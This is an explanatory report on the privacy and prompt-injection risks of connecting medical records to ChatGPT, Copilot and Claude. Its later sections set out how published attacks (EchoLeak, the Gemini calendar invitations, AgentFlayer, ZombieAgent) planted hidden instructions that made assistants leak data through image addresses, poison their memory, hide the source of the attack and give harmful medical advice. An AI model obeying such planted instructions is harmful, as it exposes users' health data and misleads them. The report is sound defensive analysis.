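# Connecting medical records to a general chatbot: prompt injection, data exposure and the defences that work

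## What is joined together when a chatbot can read medical records

A general chatbot is an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude, that one person uses for many unrelated purposes, like finding a recipe, answering a tax question, writing to a landlord or understanding a flagged lab result. During 2026, the companies behind all three gave users in the United States a way to let the chatbot read their medical records. It does so through a connector, a link that lets the chatbot read from another account or app and sometimes act in it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called its connectors "apps" in January 2026 and "plugins" by July. Connected records are the medical records, health-app data or other sensitive data that a chatbot can read through a connector.

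According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every week. A medical records connector lets them find, for example, their last four blood tests without searching two patient portals. It also gives the assistant access to those results alongside the user's email, files and old chats, and most of the security problems come from this combined access.

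### From the hospital to the reply

Before ChatGPT can use a hospital record to answer "How has my cholesterol changed?", the user has to sign in to the hospital's patient portal and agree to share the record. Lab results, visit summaries and clinical history then sync to OpenAI's own systems. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the first version, names b.well, which runs a network of US health records, as the company's partner for reaching them. The hospital and OpenAI therefore each hold a copy before the user asks anything, and b.well may keep a third, depending on its terms. Data from WHOOP and Oura wearables reaches ChatGPT through Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data, so one night's heart rate can be stored by the device's maker, on the phone and by OpenAI.

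Setting up the connector creates another copy, the Health profile. According to OpenAI's help article *Health in ChatGPT*, as of early November 2026, the user reviews a list of current conditions, medications and family history, removes outdated entries and adds missing ones. The corrections stay in ChatGPT, which cannot write to the hospital's record or to Apple Health. Telling the chatbot "I've stopped the statin" therefore doesn't inform the doctor, and the medication list in ChatGPT will then differ from the hospital's.

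The language model inside ChatGPT does not store information about this user. Apart from what it learned in training, it works from the context, which is all the text supplied to it when it writes a reply, including the request, earlier messages, memories, files and retrieved data. When the user asks the cholesterol question, ChatGPT looks up the relevant results and adds them to the context. If the user has connected a mailbox and asked about an appointment letter earlier in the same chat, the context also contains that letter.

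The reply (say, that LDL cholesterol has dropped from 160 to 120 since the spring) goes into the conversation history, the stored transcripts of the user's past chats. This copy of the lab values is easy to overlook, and it stays there after the user disconnects the hospital.

Another piece may be in memory, which consists of facts or instructions that the chatbot keeps from earlier chats and places in the context of later ones. OpenAI says in both its July announcement and its help article that conversations using the records can create memories, but the synced data does not create them directly. The number 120 in the synced file will not become a memory by itself, but information based on it still can. If the user reads the reply and types "good, so the statin is working and I'll stay on it", ChatGPT may remember that message because it is ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not explain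 in either document how ChatGPT treats a lab value repeated in its own reply.

OpenAI points users who want no memories to Temporary Chat. Since 27 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a temporary chat does not use plugins unless the user chooses a personalized temporary chat at the start. Health is a plugin, so a default temporary chat should have no access to the cholesterol results. A user who wants an answer based on them without creating memories has to choose the personalized kind before typing anything. Saving the chat afterwards turns it into a regular one, subject to the regular rules.

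The user might then ask ChatGPT to email a relative a diet plan based on the results. This leaves one copy in the sent folder and another in the relative's inbox. Email is one exit, or way for data to leave the chatbot; web requests and displayed images are others. Exfiltration is when data leaves and reaches someone who should not have it. Some copies also leave without any action by the user. In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, OpenAI reserves the right to disclose information to vendors that host its systems, run customer service or monitor safety, for as long as they perform those duties.

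Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party hides instructions in content the chatbot reads, so that the chatbot acts for the attacker instead of the user. It can work because the hidden instructions are in the same context as the user's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text to obey.

When a chatbot's context contains cholesterol results, an appointment letter and a stranger's web page, the letter or the web page could carry an attacker's instructions, and the attacker would want the results. How often all three appear together depends largely on product design, and the companies have made different choices.

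### ChatGPT: a separate space, then none

In January 2026, OpenAI released the first version to a small group of early users from a waitlist. It was a separate space inside ChatGPT that kept its memories, files, connected apps and conversations apart from those in the rest of ChatGPT. ChatGPT could use context from general chats, such as a recent house move, to make a health answer more relevant, but OpenAI promised that health information and memories would "never flow back" into other chats. If a user began a health conversation outside the space, ChatGPT would suggest moving it inside.

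This arrangement was better for security. If ChatGPT summarized an email containing malicious instructions in a general chat, there would have been no lab results in that context to steal, provided the separation worked as OpenAI described it. But context from general chats could enter the health space, which also had web search and its own connectors to outside services, including the grocery service Instacart and the fitness company Peloton.

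In July OpenAI reported that early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the space built for them. A member of its health team, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, said users had told the company that "this really wasn't working". The figure deserves some care because it comes from OpenAI and describes early testers, and OpenAI's examples of such conversations include looking for a recipe that avoids an allergen. It is good evidence that people raise health matters in whichever chat they are using, but it doesn't show whether they wanted the chatbot to have access to their hospital records at that moment.

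On 23 July 2026 OpenAI opened the feature to adult users across the United States and dropped the requirement to enter the space. ChatGPT could now, with permission, draw on connected records in any conversation, and OpenAI gave the example of weighing a dietary restriction when choosing a restaurant. The Health tab remained as the place to manage accounts and browse records. (The day before, a former Florida pastor had sued OpenAI over medical advice from a version of ChatGPT without connected records. As Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, recounts, the complaint asks a court to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it.)

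The permission was the new barrier, and its original default lasted less than eight weeks. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records to personalize a reply, and the user could allow it once or always. A request like this for the user's approval before the chatbot reads data or takes an action is a confirmation prompt. On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections, which now follow the user's global plugin setting. Unless the user has changed it, that setting is "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT read the records whenever they seem relevant and makes it ask only before a sensitive step, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the user's data.

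OpenAI again gave a figure above 70% as its reason, but this is a different figure from the July one. It reported that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. However, they made that choice when the alternative was a prompt for each use, and all of them had seen the question at least once. A person who connects a hospital account today under the default may never see it. Whether such prompts protect anyone is a separate question with its own evidence.

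Two people in one household can therefore have different settings without knowing it if one connected in August and the other in October. The setting is under Settings, then Plugins, then Health. In early November the choices were "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", the last of which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk. "Always ask" is the obvious choice for someone who wants the July behaviour back.

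Chats and files from the January version remain in a Health Project, whose memories ChatGPT cannot use elsewhere. Any user can create a similar space by setting up a project with project-only memory. Unlike the January space, such a project blocks memories from coming in as well as from going out. Project-only memory restricts only memory and past conversations, so every other chat can still use the connected records, subject to the permission setting.

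In November the feature spread to more devices. On the 17th, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (Ubergizmo, 2026) still gave no release date. Two days later OpenAI announced Android, the desktop app and dots in its release notes, as *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reported. By the 24th, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) had also reported the Android release. On Android the data comes through Health Connect, Google's counterpart to Apple Health. Health was still available only in the United States.

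Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, matter more here than the new phones do. Each dot has its own cloud computer, uses whatever apps the user connects and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September for its most expensive plans, and on 2 December *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Together with the health connector, a dot changes how the cholesterol example begins. In the version above, a person typed a question and could first have considered whether this chat was the right place for it. ChatGPT can now also send an update without being asked, because a new record has synced or it has detected a trend, so the person has no such chance to consider beforehand.

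### Copilot Health and Claude

Microsoft keeps health chats separate from its general chatbot, a separation that OpenAI removed. *Introducing Copilot Health*, by Gross, Hames and colleagues, says that Microsoft isolates the product's conversations and data from general Copilot. The records come through HealthEx, whose network includes more than 50,000 US provider organizations. In June 2026, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, the product was in preview for adults in the United States who subscribed to Microsoft's consumer 365 plans.

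Copilot Health differs from ChatGPT's January version in two of those details. First, information from a user's ordinary Copilot chats enters the health space only once, at the start, if the user agrees to a review of old conversations and picks what to keep. ChatGPT could draw on outside context whenever that seemed helpful. Second, Microsoft does not store the connected records in Copilot Health. The chatbot reads them during a conversation, or to generate the "insights" on the user's home page. For the cholesterol question, this means there is no synced copy of the records. Microsoft still keeps the transcript, for 18 months by default, and a Health Profile, a short summary of the user's age, history and goals that the user can edit or delete.

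Claude has no health space and reads linked medical records in an ordinary conversation. In January 2026 Anthropic introduced connectors that let paying subscribers in the United States link their records, also through HealthEx. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic keeps the health data out of Claude's memory and does not train models on it. Those terms may have changed since launch. OpenAI rewrote its own terms twice within a year, so anyone setting up the connection should check Anthropic's current documentation.

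The three products protect health data at different points. Copilot Health keeps health conversations separate from all others. Claude, if the launch terms still hold, keeps data from the connector out of memory. This stops a diagnosis from surfacing in next month's chat about holidays but doesn't limit what else is in the context today. Since July, ChatGPT has relied on the permission setting and a check before health information goes out through another plugin. Copilot's arrangement looks the strongest on paper against a hostile document, because the document and the lab results are less likely to be in the same conversation. But OpenAI's testers mostly ignored this kind of arrangement, and a user who gets tired of switching spaces can paste the lab results into the general chat, where the separation no longer helps.

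### Training and advertising

Promises about training should be cited with their dates, because OpenAI's have changed within the year and the older wording is still easy to find. In January the company excluded conversations in the health space from training. *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an OpenAI help article from the waitlist months, extended this exclusion to files and memories. The later versions differ from these.

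| Date (2026) | Synced records | Conversations that use them | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July (OpenAI) | No training | No training, whatever the user's general setting | No ad targeting on the records or on conversations that use them |
| Early November (OpenAI) | No training | Same as July | Same as July |
| 19 November (OpenAI) | No training | May be used to improve models, depending on the user's setting | No ad targeting on synced data; no mention of conversations |

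The November notice reverses the July promise for conversations. The change covers conversations that reference the connected data and content derived from that data, so it plainly includes the reply about LDL falling from 160 to 120. OpenAI says the purpose is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". The original promise still protects the record file itself, but once ChatGPT has repeated a number from the file in a chat, the user's general training setting determines whether that chat can be used for training.

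That setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for consumer accounts, as The AI Downside, a small blog, explained in September in *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). A person who connected a hospital in August, relying on the July promise, and has never opened the Data Controls page may therefore now be supplying health conversations for training. Turning the setting off does not affect data that OpenAI has already used. The AI Downside also relays complaints from users who found the setting on again after an app update or a change of plan. These forum reports are hard to assess, but checking the setting after an update takes little effort.

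OpenAI's notice does not state whether the new rule applies to conversations from before 19 November. Its advertising promise, as worded, now covers only records, while the July version also covered conversations. The change may be loose drafting. OpenAI has not announced that it will target ads based on health conversations, and the notice repeats that the company does not sell personal data. Still, a hospital or employer that quotes the July sentence to reassure people is relying on wording OpenAI has since dropped.

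Microsoft's policy was simpler as of June 2026. The company said it would not train on what users share with Copilot Health, use it to build advertising profiles, or sell it to insurers, employers or advertisers. This too is a company policy, which Microsoft can revise. OpenAI commits to publishing any updated notice with its date, but says only that it "may" email users about a material change.

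### Why HIPAA does not apply

The main health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds only particular kinds of organization, so its protection does not follow medical records everywhere, although many people assume they are legally protected wherever they go. The law applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the clearinghouses that process their claims, which it calls covered entities. It also applies to business associates, which handle records on behalf of covered entities and sign a contract, the Business Associate Agreement, that passes the duties on to them.

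A hospital is a covered entity, so HIPAA governs its copy of the cholesterol results. When the patient asks the hospital to send the results to a consumer app, the company behind the app receives them on the patient's behalf, not the hospital's. The company is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA does not govern its copy, even though it contains the same results.

Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not describe the product as HIPAA compliant at launch. OpenAI also offers no Business Associate Agreement for it. Microsoft calls Copilot Health a direct-to-consumer wellness product and notes that HIPAA does not apply to most such products. OpenAI does sell other versions, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, that support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA binds a doctor's office, but not its patients, whatever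 software the staff use, so a receptionist who uploads a patient's chart to a personal ChatGPT account may be putting the office in breach.

Some laws do apply to the consumer products. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the data it collects may count as consumer health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar Nevada law. Beyond such laws, users depend largely on the company's own terms. OpenAI's terms allow it to disclose personal data to meet a legal obligation, to protect itself against liability, or in connection with a business transaction.

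## Listing who can reach the records, and by what route

A company's terms bind the company but not a stranger who hides instructions in an email, so anyone who connects medical records to a chatbot also needs a list of the ways those records could get out. The list has three columns: sources that an outsider can write to, stores of sensitive data, and ways for data to leave. A route combines one entry from each column, such as an email with hidden instructions, a stored lab result, and a web request that carries the result to the email's sender.

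OpenAI examines ChatGPT in much the same way, using what it calls source-sink analysis (*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, 2026). An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party.

The same account can belong in several columns. A mailbox is a source because anyone can send mail to it, a store because it holds appointment letters, and an exit if the chatbot can send mail from it. Medical records are both a store and a source, since other people write the notes, referral letters and attachments in them. An outsider would find it much harder to get text into a hospital chart than into an inbox, but the chart still belongs in the source column.

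The source column is the hardest to fill in, because a list of connected accounts shows what the chatbot can read but not who can write to them. The same difficulty arises in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of add-on skills for AI agents. It classifies skills by whether they can read private data or communicate externally, but treats exposure to untrusted content as a matter of how an attack arrives. The person drawing up the inventory therefore has to ask who can put text into each connector, including ones that seem private, such as a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

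### The lethal trifecta

The three columns follow an idea from Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. By then he had collected such exploits against more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out.

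A vendor can't do this for a combination that the user assembles from several companies' tools. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), on the risks of a common standard for connectors, recommends enabling fewer tools, partly because the standard makes it easy to grant broad access without understanding the consequences. But a person who wants the chatbot to read a cholesterol result, look up the current guideline and write to the doctor needs all three parts of the trifecta.

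Some people think the rule is too strict. The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should build in tolerances and redundancy, like the Victorian engineers who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, replied that an attacker will look for the 1% of cases where a defence fails. His argument is stronger when attacks are easy to repeat: if a hidden instruction works 1% of the time and 100,000 chatbots read it, it works about 1,000 times. Redundancy reduces that number, and models have become more resistant to attack. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its coding agent, and an employee suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a title for the results. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The test also involved coding tasks, so it is a weak reason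 to drop a route from a medical inventory.

The trifecta also leaves out every harm except data theft. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* gives the example of an insurer's agent that reads a claim containing hidden instructions and pays the attacker €4,800, without leaking any confidential data. Blue41 sells monitoring for such agents, but Willison concedes the same gap. With medical records, a hostile document could cause the chatbot to give a wrong answer about a drug.

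### The Rule of Two

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, built on the trifecta in October 2025. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a booking or a file, so the rule covers cases like the insurance payout. The rule's name comes from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. Willison recounted in *Chromium Docs* (2025) that the guideline lets code have at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

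Meta requires supervision, by human approval or another reliable check, if an agent must process untrusted input (A), access sensitive systems or private data (B), and make changes or communicate externally (C) without starting a new session with a fresh context. Its example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by keeping it away from real private data. To restrict C, the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

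For medical records, the most practical option is usually to remove C (changing things or communicating externally). Removing B (access to private data) defeats the purpose of connecting them, and A (untrusted input) is hard to remove because the records themselves contain other people's text. Meta also permits a one-way switch during a session, which suits this case well. The chatbot could read about statins on the web first, then lose web requests and email before it opens the records. A hostile web page could still distort the answer, but it would have no known way to send out data from the records.

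Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule but found a fault in it. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A (reading hostile text) and C (changing things) "safe", although an agent that does both may do harm without seeing any private data (B). Willison also reports a reply from Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading fixes the fault but makes B very broad. An inventory based on it has to include whatever the chatbot can alter, such as the calendar with the user's appointments.

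Memory causes more trouble because the rule applies to only one session at a time. In the usual attack, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, an untrusted channel writes something that a trusted channel later retrieves. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to use a particular clearing firm in expense summaries, and the agent keeps this as a default rule after the note is gone. Private data can persist too. In one test in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a confidential financial forecast on day 1 and writes it into a report on day 4.

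Suppose a chatbot reads a hostile web page on Monday and saves an instruction from it to memory. On Thursday it opens the medical records and sends an email, without reading anything new from outside. Neither session appears to have all three properties, yet the attacker gets the results. Treating memory as untrusted would catch this, but would also restrict how the chatbot can use it. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of a session with a user preference, a private email and a web excerpt. A single label for the whole session would have to be "untrusted and secret", which makes most of the memory unusable, so AgentKernel labels each item separately. A user whose chatbot has no such labels can list memory as an untrusted source or turn it off.

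The exception for supervised agents is also wide. Meta's own personal agent, Muse, can read mail, browse the web, send email and make purchases. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything that reaches the internet, and Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions. This counts as supervision, so an agent can have all three properties and still comply with the rule. The protection depends on the supervisor, and Meta warned in 2025 that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

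### Counting the routes

A user's chatbot might read email, a calendar and the web, all of which outsiders can write to. The sensitive data is in email, memory and past chats, and it can leave by web request or by email. With three sources, three stores and two exits, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 routes to examine.

Connecting medical records adds a fourth store and a fourth source. The store alone would bring the total to 24, and the two together bring it to 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

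| Setup | Sources | Stores | Exits | Routes | Routes that expose the record itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical records | Email, calendar, web | Email, memory, past chats | Web requests, sending email | 18 | 0 |
| Records connected | The same, plus records | The same, plus records | The same | 32 | 8 |
| Separate health space with web search | Web, records | Records, health memories, health chats, context from other chats | Web requests | 8 | 2 |
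| Records connected, every known exit closed | Email, calendar, web, records | Email, memory, past chats, records | None | 0 | 0 |

The third row follows ChatGPT's health space of January 2026. OpenAI allowed web search and its longer "deep research" there, and none of the apps it listed for the space was a mailbox or a calendar. The space therefore has 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 routes. Ordinary chats outside it keep their original 18, so the account has 26 in total, which is not far below 32. The separation makes more difference to the record itself, reducing the routes that can expose it from 8 to 2. This assumes the user keeps health conversations inside the space and connects no further apps there.

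In the last row, 4 × 4 × 0 = 0, but the zero covers only the exits on the list. A single unlisted exit would make the product 16. Even with no exits, an attacker's instructions can still reach the context and spoil the answer. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for an optional setting that restricts outgoing connections, says that risk may remain through "newly discovered techniques". Claude's restrictions on web requests had such a gap until 2026. Willison reported in July that a researcher had used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed it.

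The count is the number of routes to check and doesn't measure how likely a leak is. A setup with 32 routes is not 1.8 times as likely to leak as one with 18, and one unguarded route can be worse than 31 guarded ones. The total also depends on how finely the user divides the entries. "Web requests" covers searches, links and images, and listing those separately would double the total from 32 to 64. Adding memory as a source instead, as the Monday and Thursday example suggests, would raise it from 32 to 40.

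The note beside each route matters more. It should record whether the chatbot can have the source and the store in the same context, whether it asks before using the exit, and who could see what comes out. On the last point, OpenAI similarly advises workspace administrators to allow an app to write only if they are confident that no malicious outsider can see the result. A route stays on the list even if the chatbot asks for confirmation. Counting the routes also helps to decide where to start, since closing one of the two exits removes 16 of the 32 routes, while disconnecting the calendar removes 8. This fits Willison's view that the exit is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to cut.

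### Five kinds of adversary

The count mainly covers strangers who send content and wait for the chatbot to read it. They need no password or access to the hospital. Underhill reported in August that criminals were developing tools to do this (*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of such attacks rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detection may account for some of the rise.

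A malicious app maker has a stronger position, because the user installs the app. The app's description enters the chatbot's context, where it can carry instructions, and any data the chatbot passes to the app goes straight to its maker. The app is therefore both a source and an exit, so adding one would raise the example from 32 routes to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. It doesn't need permission to read the records if another connector already has it. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a "random fact of the day" tool used a trusted WhatsApp connector to take the user's message history. The leak can also look like routine traffic. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of malicious add-on skills, includes one that hides the data in what appears to be a telemetry header.

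Someone with access to the account, such as a former partner who knows the password or a relative with an unlocked phone, can ask the chatbot for a summary of the user's medical history. Blocking the routes by which data could leave the chatbot does not prevent this. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, helps against a stolen password but not against a person holding the unlocked phone. The January health space offered little protection either, because OpenAI kept health chats visible in the user's ordinary chat history.

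A thief can steal stored copies of the records without going through the chatbot, so the inventory needs a separate list of them: the hospital's record, the synced copy at OpenAI, the transcripts and the sent mail. Keeping fewer copies for less time leaves less to steal. Encryption helps if the thief cannot also get the key. In September 2026, Meta promised to release a version of Muse later that year in which only the user would hold the key.

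Finally, records can leak by accident, without an adversary. A user asks for a diet plan to send to a relative, and the chatbot includes the diagnosis that explains it. Nobody planted an instruction, so the source column doesn't apply, which leaves 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of store and exit to check in the example. Some accidents don't need an exit either, as when a reply about holiday plans mentions a pregnancy while a colleague is looking at the screen.

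## Hidden instructions in shared documents, messages and records

A stranger who wants someone's cholesterol results can hide instructions in an email and wait for the recipient to ask the chatbot to summarise the week's mail. The recipient may never open the email.

### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, after the language used to query them. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type a command into the box for a name. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

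A language model has no separate channel for data. The operator's rules, the user's request and a connected email all arrive in the same context, where hostile content can influence the output alongside legitimate instructions, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how AI agents disclose private context. Companies mark where outside text begins and train models not to follow instructions in it. But the marks are part of the same context, and the training works only most of the time, so neither is as reliable as a database's separation of instructions from data, which works every time.

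Checking the input is harder too. A form can reject a date of birth that isn't a date, but ordinary language has no fixed format to check against, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's response can vary, while a database runs the same command the same way each time. An attack that fails once may therefore work on a later attempt, so one successful test of a defence is weak evidence that it is reliable.

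Prompt injection can affect anything the chatbot has permission to use, whereas SQL injection usually harms one database. Injected text can change which tool the model picks, what it passes to the tool and how it interprets the result. For example, instructions hidden in an appointment letter can turn a request to summarize the letter into a search of the user's files.

### The stages of an attack

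The attacker places the text somewhere the chatbot will read it, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a shared file or a web page. One poisoned page can affect everyone whose chatbot retrieves it. Attackers can hide the text from people by using white letters on a white background or tiny type, or by putting it at the bottom of a long thread. Some Unicode characters reach the model but never appear on the screen, and images and audio can also carry instructions.

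Next, the user asks for something harmless and the chatbot retrieves the hostile text. The attacker doesn't control this step, and the attack fails if the search never finds the text. Recent mail and this week's calendar events are good places to hide it because people ask about them every day.

For the attack to work, the model must then follow the hidden instructions. Filters catch crude commands, so researchers have disguised theirs as business requests or added a story about a colleague with a deadline. In some of the calendar attacks described below, they also made the instructions conditional, so that nothing happened until the user thanked the assistant.

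In the last stage, the attacker conceals the attack by adding an instruction not to mention the source, and the user receives a normal-looking answer while the data is sent out in the background.

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks into seven stages, including persisting in memory and spreading to other systems. At least 21 of the 36 studies and incidents they examined involved four or more stages.

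### What the victim has to do

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to click on or open anything. The term fits chatbots only loosely, since someone still has to ask the chatbot a question. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) uses "1/2-click" for attacks that start when a user asks about meetings or mail. The label matters less than whether the victim could reasonably avoid the step. People can decline to upload a stranger's file, but they can't use an email connector without asking about email.

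Four published attacks cover both situations. Reddy and Gujral analyse EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot. Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* and Radware's *ZombieAgent* concern ChatGPT.

| Attack | Victim's action | What the researchers achieved | Fix | Known real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
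| EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot a work question | Took confidential data from Copilot's context | May 2025 | None; Microsoft found no evidence of use |
| Calendar invitations, on Gemini | Asks about upcoming events | Took emails and location, streamed video, controlled home devices | By late June 2025 | None; researchers used their own accounts |
| AgentFlayer, on ChatGPT | Uploads a file | Took secret keys from a connected Google Drive | Zenity Labs gives no date | None reported by Zenity Labs |
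| ZombieAgent, on ChatGPT | Asks about email, or shares a file | Took mail, chats and memories; falsified medical history | 16 December 2025 | None reported by Radware |

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot began with an outsider's email, which got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier because it was worded like a normal request to a human colleague. When an employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with the company's own files, and its reply included an image whose web address contained the confidential data. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw at most a broken image.

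Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. In June it published its findings and called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention that the patches reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. This would be a serious drawback for a patient, because referral letters and appointment notices are also outside messages.

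In the calendar attacks, the instructions were hidden in the title of an invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the title, which brought the instructions into its context. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios using invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini deleted appointments, opened the windows of a connected home and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. In one test, it announced that the user's medical results showed a disease, which the researchers had made up, and then verbally abused the user.

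Delaying the instruction until the user said "thank you" got around a restriction in Gemini. Google had built Gemini from several agents and prevented the calendar agent from starting the home agent directly. But the calendar agent's output went to a central model that could start any of them, and the instruction stayed there until the user's next message.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. The rating depends partly on likelihood, which they scored as the average of six factors, each worth up to 3. Most of the attacks got 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for modest expertise, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing only an email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for relying on a common user request. These scores average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely", but the scale measures how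 easy an attack is, so an attack with that label may still be rare.

Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. By 26 June it had added more confirmation prompts, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text. In a statement that day, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working. The researchers estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. A calendar setting that accepts invitations only from known senders also helps, but not against a spouse or an employer, who may have more interest in someone's health than a stranger.

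A calendar connected to ChatGPT could be a way in too. Radware warns that anything ChatGPT reads through a connector can carry instructions.

AgentFlayer requires more of the victim, who must upload a document from an untrusted source and ask for a summary. Tiny white text in the document instructs ChatGPT to search the user's Google Drive for API keys (secret codes that let one program use another) and put them in an image address. OpenAI already checked such addresses before displaying images, but the check accepted addresses on Microsoft's cloud storage, where the researchers could read a log of every request. Zenity Labs says any connected service would have been as exposed as Drive.

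Zenity Labs still calls this a zero-click attack because the user clicks on nothing after the upload. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes a version that required no upload. Someone only had to share the document with the victim, so refusing to upload strangers' files would not have stopped it.

### ZombieAgent: an attack that stayed in memory

The security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, a theft of Gmail data through ChatGPT's research agent, and OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT uses web addresses. Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, got around that restriction and then found a way to make ChatGPT leak data continuously, rather than once as in EchoLeak and AgentFlayer.

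ZombieAgent could enter through an email or a shared file. In the email attack, the attacker sent a message with hidden instructions. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT read the inbox, found the instructions and sent the data out before the user saw any reply. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so security software on the user's computer would have had little to detect. In the file attack, the victim shared a file with ChatGPT, and Babo used it to reach ChatGPT's memory.

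OpenAI had anticipated part of this. After using a connector, ChatGPT could not use memory in the same chat, so a hostile email could not directly save a memory. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But it could still read its memory first and then use a connector, and a shared file could make it create, change or delete memories.

Babo's file planted two rules. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT had to find an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and carry out its instructions. It also had to save any sensitive information the user shared. ChatGPT therefore kept sending data out under the first rule and adding to memory under the second. The ban on opening web addresses from memory apparently did not apply, because the addresses were in the email.

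After a user shared the file once, ChatGPT ran the attacker's task before each answer, so it could also leak a new diagnosis the user mentioned in another chat days later.

Babo also changed the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful, misleading medical advice. Radware reports this in one sentence that doesn't give the condition, the advice or the number of trials, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. It is still the demonstration closest to this report's subject. The attack did not need to send data out, so blocking outgoing data would not have prevented it.

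A fourth variant spread the attack by having ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which emailed the same instructions to each address. The attack didn't depend on whether recipients trusted the sender, because ChatGPT was reading the emails.

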